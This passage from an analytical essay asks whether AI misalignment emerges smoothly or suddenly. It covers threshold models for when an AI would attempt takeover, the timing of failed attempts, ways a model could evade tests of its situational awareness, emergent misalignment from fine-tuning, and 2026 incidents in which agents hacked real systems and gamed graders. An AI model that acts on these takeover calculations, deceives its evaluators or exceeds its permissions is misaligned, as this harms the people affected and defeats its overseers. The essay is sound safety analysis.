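| 3 | 58% | 58,000 | 60,000 | Obeys |
| 4 | 62% | 62,000 | 60,000 | Tries to take control |

The smallest improvement in the table is the only one that changes the system's conduct. Its conduct might also change without the system becoming stronger. If version 3 had a 62% chance but believed it had 58%, it could cross the threshold by learning one more fact about itself, such as that the off switch depends on software it can edit. Years of steady growth in self-knowledge could therefore lead to an abrupt change in behaviour.

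Cotra (2023) makes a similar argument in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. Cotra expects no sharp line between models with and without situational awareness. But a model that tries to maximise its reward will mostly be helpful while people control the servers it runs on. Once companies have deployed it widely and people have less control, its best option might suddenly be to seize those servers and set its own reward.

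Cotra also explains why ordinary safety tests might not settle whether a model would do this. Suppose developers need tens of thousands of examples to teach good behaviour to a model with 10 billion parameters, 1,000 for one with 100 billion, and about three for one with 10 trillion. They would get these results if larger models were more inclined to behave well. They would also get them if larger models were quicker to work out what people want to see, and would stop behaving well just as quickly once nobody could retrain them.

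### Early attempts that fail

A system that has to choose when to act can misjudge the timing. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that mistakenly believes it can take over the world will come before one that can. The essay compares it to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. Such an AGI would be good at tasks where experience provides feedback, such as manipulating public opinion, but worse at fighting a war, which requires a model of cause and effect that is hard to test in advance. In the factory, version 2 might try to take control because it estimates its chance of success at 65%, when the true chance is 40%.

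One reply, in the discussion of *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?*, is that training selects against systems that misjudge their chances, because they would, for example, lose money on the stock market. That is a good reason to expect a system to forecast stock prices accurately, since a trader discovers its mistakes every day, but a weaker reason to expect it to forecast a takeover accurately, since no system can practise one. Some of the caution learned from trading might still carry over.

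An AI that correctly judges its chances to be poor might still attempt a takeover. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* imagines an unreleased model that has finished its main training. The model knows that further training will soon turn it into something with different goals, and that competitors are training models too. The essay concludes that the model might do best to attempt a takeover even if it would very probably fail.

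The threshold formula shows why. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the pump company will soon replace the factory system with one that makes none of the pumps the current system values. Obedience is then worth only 0.3 × 60,000 = 18,000 pumps, and the threshold falls from 60% to 18%. Version 1, with its 20% chance of success, would try to take control, although it would probably fail. If the successor would still make 50,000 of those pumps, obedience would be worth 53,000 and version 1 would wait. The same essay describes this possibility as worrying, because an AI that expects later AIs to share some of its goals has a reason to wait and avoid alarming people.

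Waiting is also risky for an AI if training gradually changes its goals. *Can the AI afford to wait?* proposes that an AI would weigh this "goal decay" against its growing chance of success. If a month's wait raised that chance from 20% to 22%, but the AI's goals had only an 80% chance of surviving the month, its chance of succeeding with those goals intact would fall to 17.6%. An AI that already behaves as its trainers want might keep its goals, since its training score no longer depends on them. But for the same reason, training would not protect them from accidental change.

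Commenters on that essay disagreed about how far such calculations apply. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of takeover to behave quite rationally. Another answered that training might make a system good at modelling the world without making it good at reasoning about its own future goals, so some systems would act too early and others would wait too long. A third pointed out that people rarely consider taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably look for less risky ways to get what it wants.

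A failed attempt only helps if people recognise it and have time to respond. A commenter on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* distinguishes the level of ability at which an AI would attack humanity from the level at which it would succeed. A larger gap gives people more time. But another commenter argues that developers fix software faster than society notices a problem, so they might close the gap by removing the bugs that made early attempts fail. An attempt may also be hard to recognise. The essay on weak AGIs suggests that a model might ask its developers to stop training new models because the next one could kill them. That warning might be true without being the model's whole reason for asking.

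### Whether developers could keep a system unaware

A system that does not know its situation cannot wait for that situation to improve. In the discussion about weak AGIs, one commenter claimed that developers can measure situational awareness and prevent it. In this proposal, the model's weights never change during use, and it remembers only what developers choose to store. Developers record the model's inputs and actions in the real world, then replay slightly altered versions of those inputs in a simulator. If the model does the same thing both times, it has not noticed the difference.

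The commenter gave the example of a system that lands a rocket. Developers could add to its instructions the claim that the rocket carries 100 passengers who want to shut down AI research. This addition should not change how the system controls the engines.

The other participant doubted that this would work in general. They argued that a sufficiently intelligent model would probably become situationally aware whatever its developers wanted, and that it might deceive anyone who tried to measure its awareness. Even if one company succeeded, somebody could connect its model to other software and give the combined system the awareness the model lacked. The first commenter replied that the surrounding software could contain information about the real world as long as the model did not use it to misbehave.

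The two commenters were partly talking about different things. The first meant knowledge that the system is not in a simulation, while the second meant knowledge that it is an AI, built by people and running on hardware. The replay test suits a rocket controller, which receives few inputs and doesn't need news about AI. A factory system that reads email and searches the web would be much harder to test, because its developers would have to simulate all the people and companies it deals with. Cotra notes that once a system has earned a lot of money and changed the world, it would be hard to remove every clue that this has happened. Systems that know more about their circumstances are also more useful, so customers want them.

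The test also misses any model that would misbehave only after seeing one particular sign of weakness, if no replay contains that sign. Current models can already tell many tests from real use, so developers who rely on models not knowing they are being tested would have to remove knowledge the models have.

### A change of character during training

Training can also change a model's conduct by altering its disposition, without the model planning or waiting. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave bad answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions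 20% of the time, up from 0%, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

They call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, so what the model learned depended on the apparent intention behind the code. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had chosen in advance.

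In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

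The researchers then used a second network to break the model's activations into about 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features. They looked for features that had become more active and tested the effects of strengthening or weakening them. The feature with the largest effect is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Pretraining may have taught the model to imitate many characters, and the easiest way to learn to give bad advice may have been to act more like a character who would give it.

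When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. But the toxic persona feature was already much more active at 5%, when the tests still detected no misalignment. This is a useful early warning, although the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The change was also easy to reverse, as training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned model's misalignment score to 0.1%.

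A model can therefore start to behave very differently while its knowledge stays the same and its skills barely change. It doesn't need a plan, a lasting goal or an estimate of its own power to do so. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "non-goal-directed".

### Whether the change is sharp or smooth

An earlier study reported a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour during this kind of training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reliably reproduce it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The direction of the weight changes turned suddenly around step 200 of the first round, but not in later rounds. Such turns did not consistently match changes in the model's answers.

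They also found that a model's apparent recovery can be misleading. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The fast repair in the persona study needs to be checked for the same effect of answer length.

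Betley and colleagues tested 32-billion-parameter Qwen models every 10 training steps. The models trained on secure code and those trained on insecure code both changed quickly at first, then began to diverge after about 40 steps. From then on, the insecure models gave steadily higher probability to misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found a mostly smooth pattern in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Misalignment grew logarithmically as the model's error on the bad training data fell, but in some runs the error itself fell very quickly.

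Schreiber and Goldstein's results look more abrupt. Of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one run of the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of a copy trained on secure code, then worsened sharply after step 8 of 40. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, so stopping there would have kept most of the skill and prevented most of the harm. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is dependable, because in their smaller model, learning to write insecure code and becoming misaligned were harder to separate.

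Part of this abruptness may come from the measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if they find no statistically significant difference between the two copies, but a difference could be too small to detect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small difference at the first training step. Training on insecure code for one step pushed a 14-billion-parameter model towards misaligned answers slightly more than training on the same code presented as educational. The difference was about 7% of the push that both had in common. Even after 375 steps, the model's written answers did not show this difference, and if anything the educational copies answered worse.

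Many of these studies also count an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. An answer whose score falls gradually from 35 to 25 therefore changes category, just as exact-match tests made gradual progress look like a jump. I think the evidence favours a tendency toward misalignment that begins early and grows fairly smoothly, with visible misbehaviour appearing later and sometimes abruptly. Even a smooth change can surprise people. Schreiber and Goldstein's whole training run had only 43 steps, so a developer who tested the model only before and after would see a well-behaved model replaced by a badly behaved one.

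### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together over several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). That month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

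Gradualists can fairly count these incidents as the kind of warning they expect, because the damage was far from catastrophic and people found out and began to investigate and change their safeguards. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but adds that it might be the last one people get.

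However, the warnings came later than gradualists would like. Anthropic examined four similar incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises, and reported that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It is still unclear whether such misbehaviour emerges suddenly in training. METR lists this among the questions that investigators should answer after an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

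The incidents also point to a different danger from the one Bostrom described. In its four cases, Anthropic found recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. This is a problem for the proposal to keep models from telling simulations and reality apart, because a model that attacks simulated targets when asked may also attack real ones if it can't tell the difference.

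The incidents also don't suggest that a system needs a stable self-model to do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, which may have kept their effort going for days even if no single agent held a goal for that long. But a system that successfully followed Bostrom's strategy would cause no incident until it was strong enough, so the lack of hidden long-term goals in these cases is only weak evidence that no model has them.

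An experiment at Anthropic suggests how training could produce this kind of behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based on the July incidents, the trained model attacked outside systems to get a better score, which it had never done before this training. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or gain rewards beyond the current task. They think cheating during training plausibly contributed to the real incidents, but they have not shown that it caused them.

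When there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the same model appeared well aligned, and the problem was hard to detect with ordinary safety tests. Its conduct could therefore change from one task to the next with no change in its weights and no long-term plan, simply because it recognised that its work was being scored. A factory system like this could pass an inspection on Monday, then falsify the production count on Tuesday when the manager announced a target.
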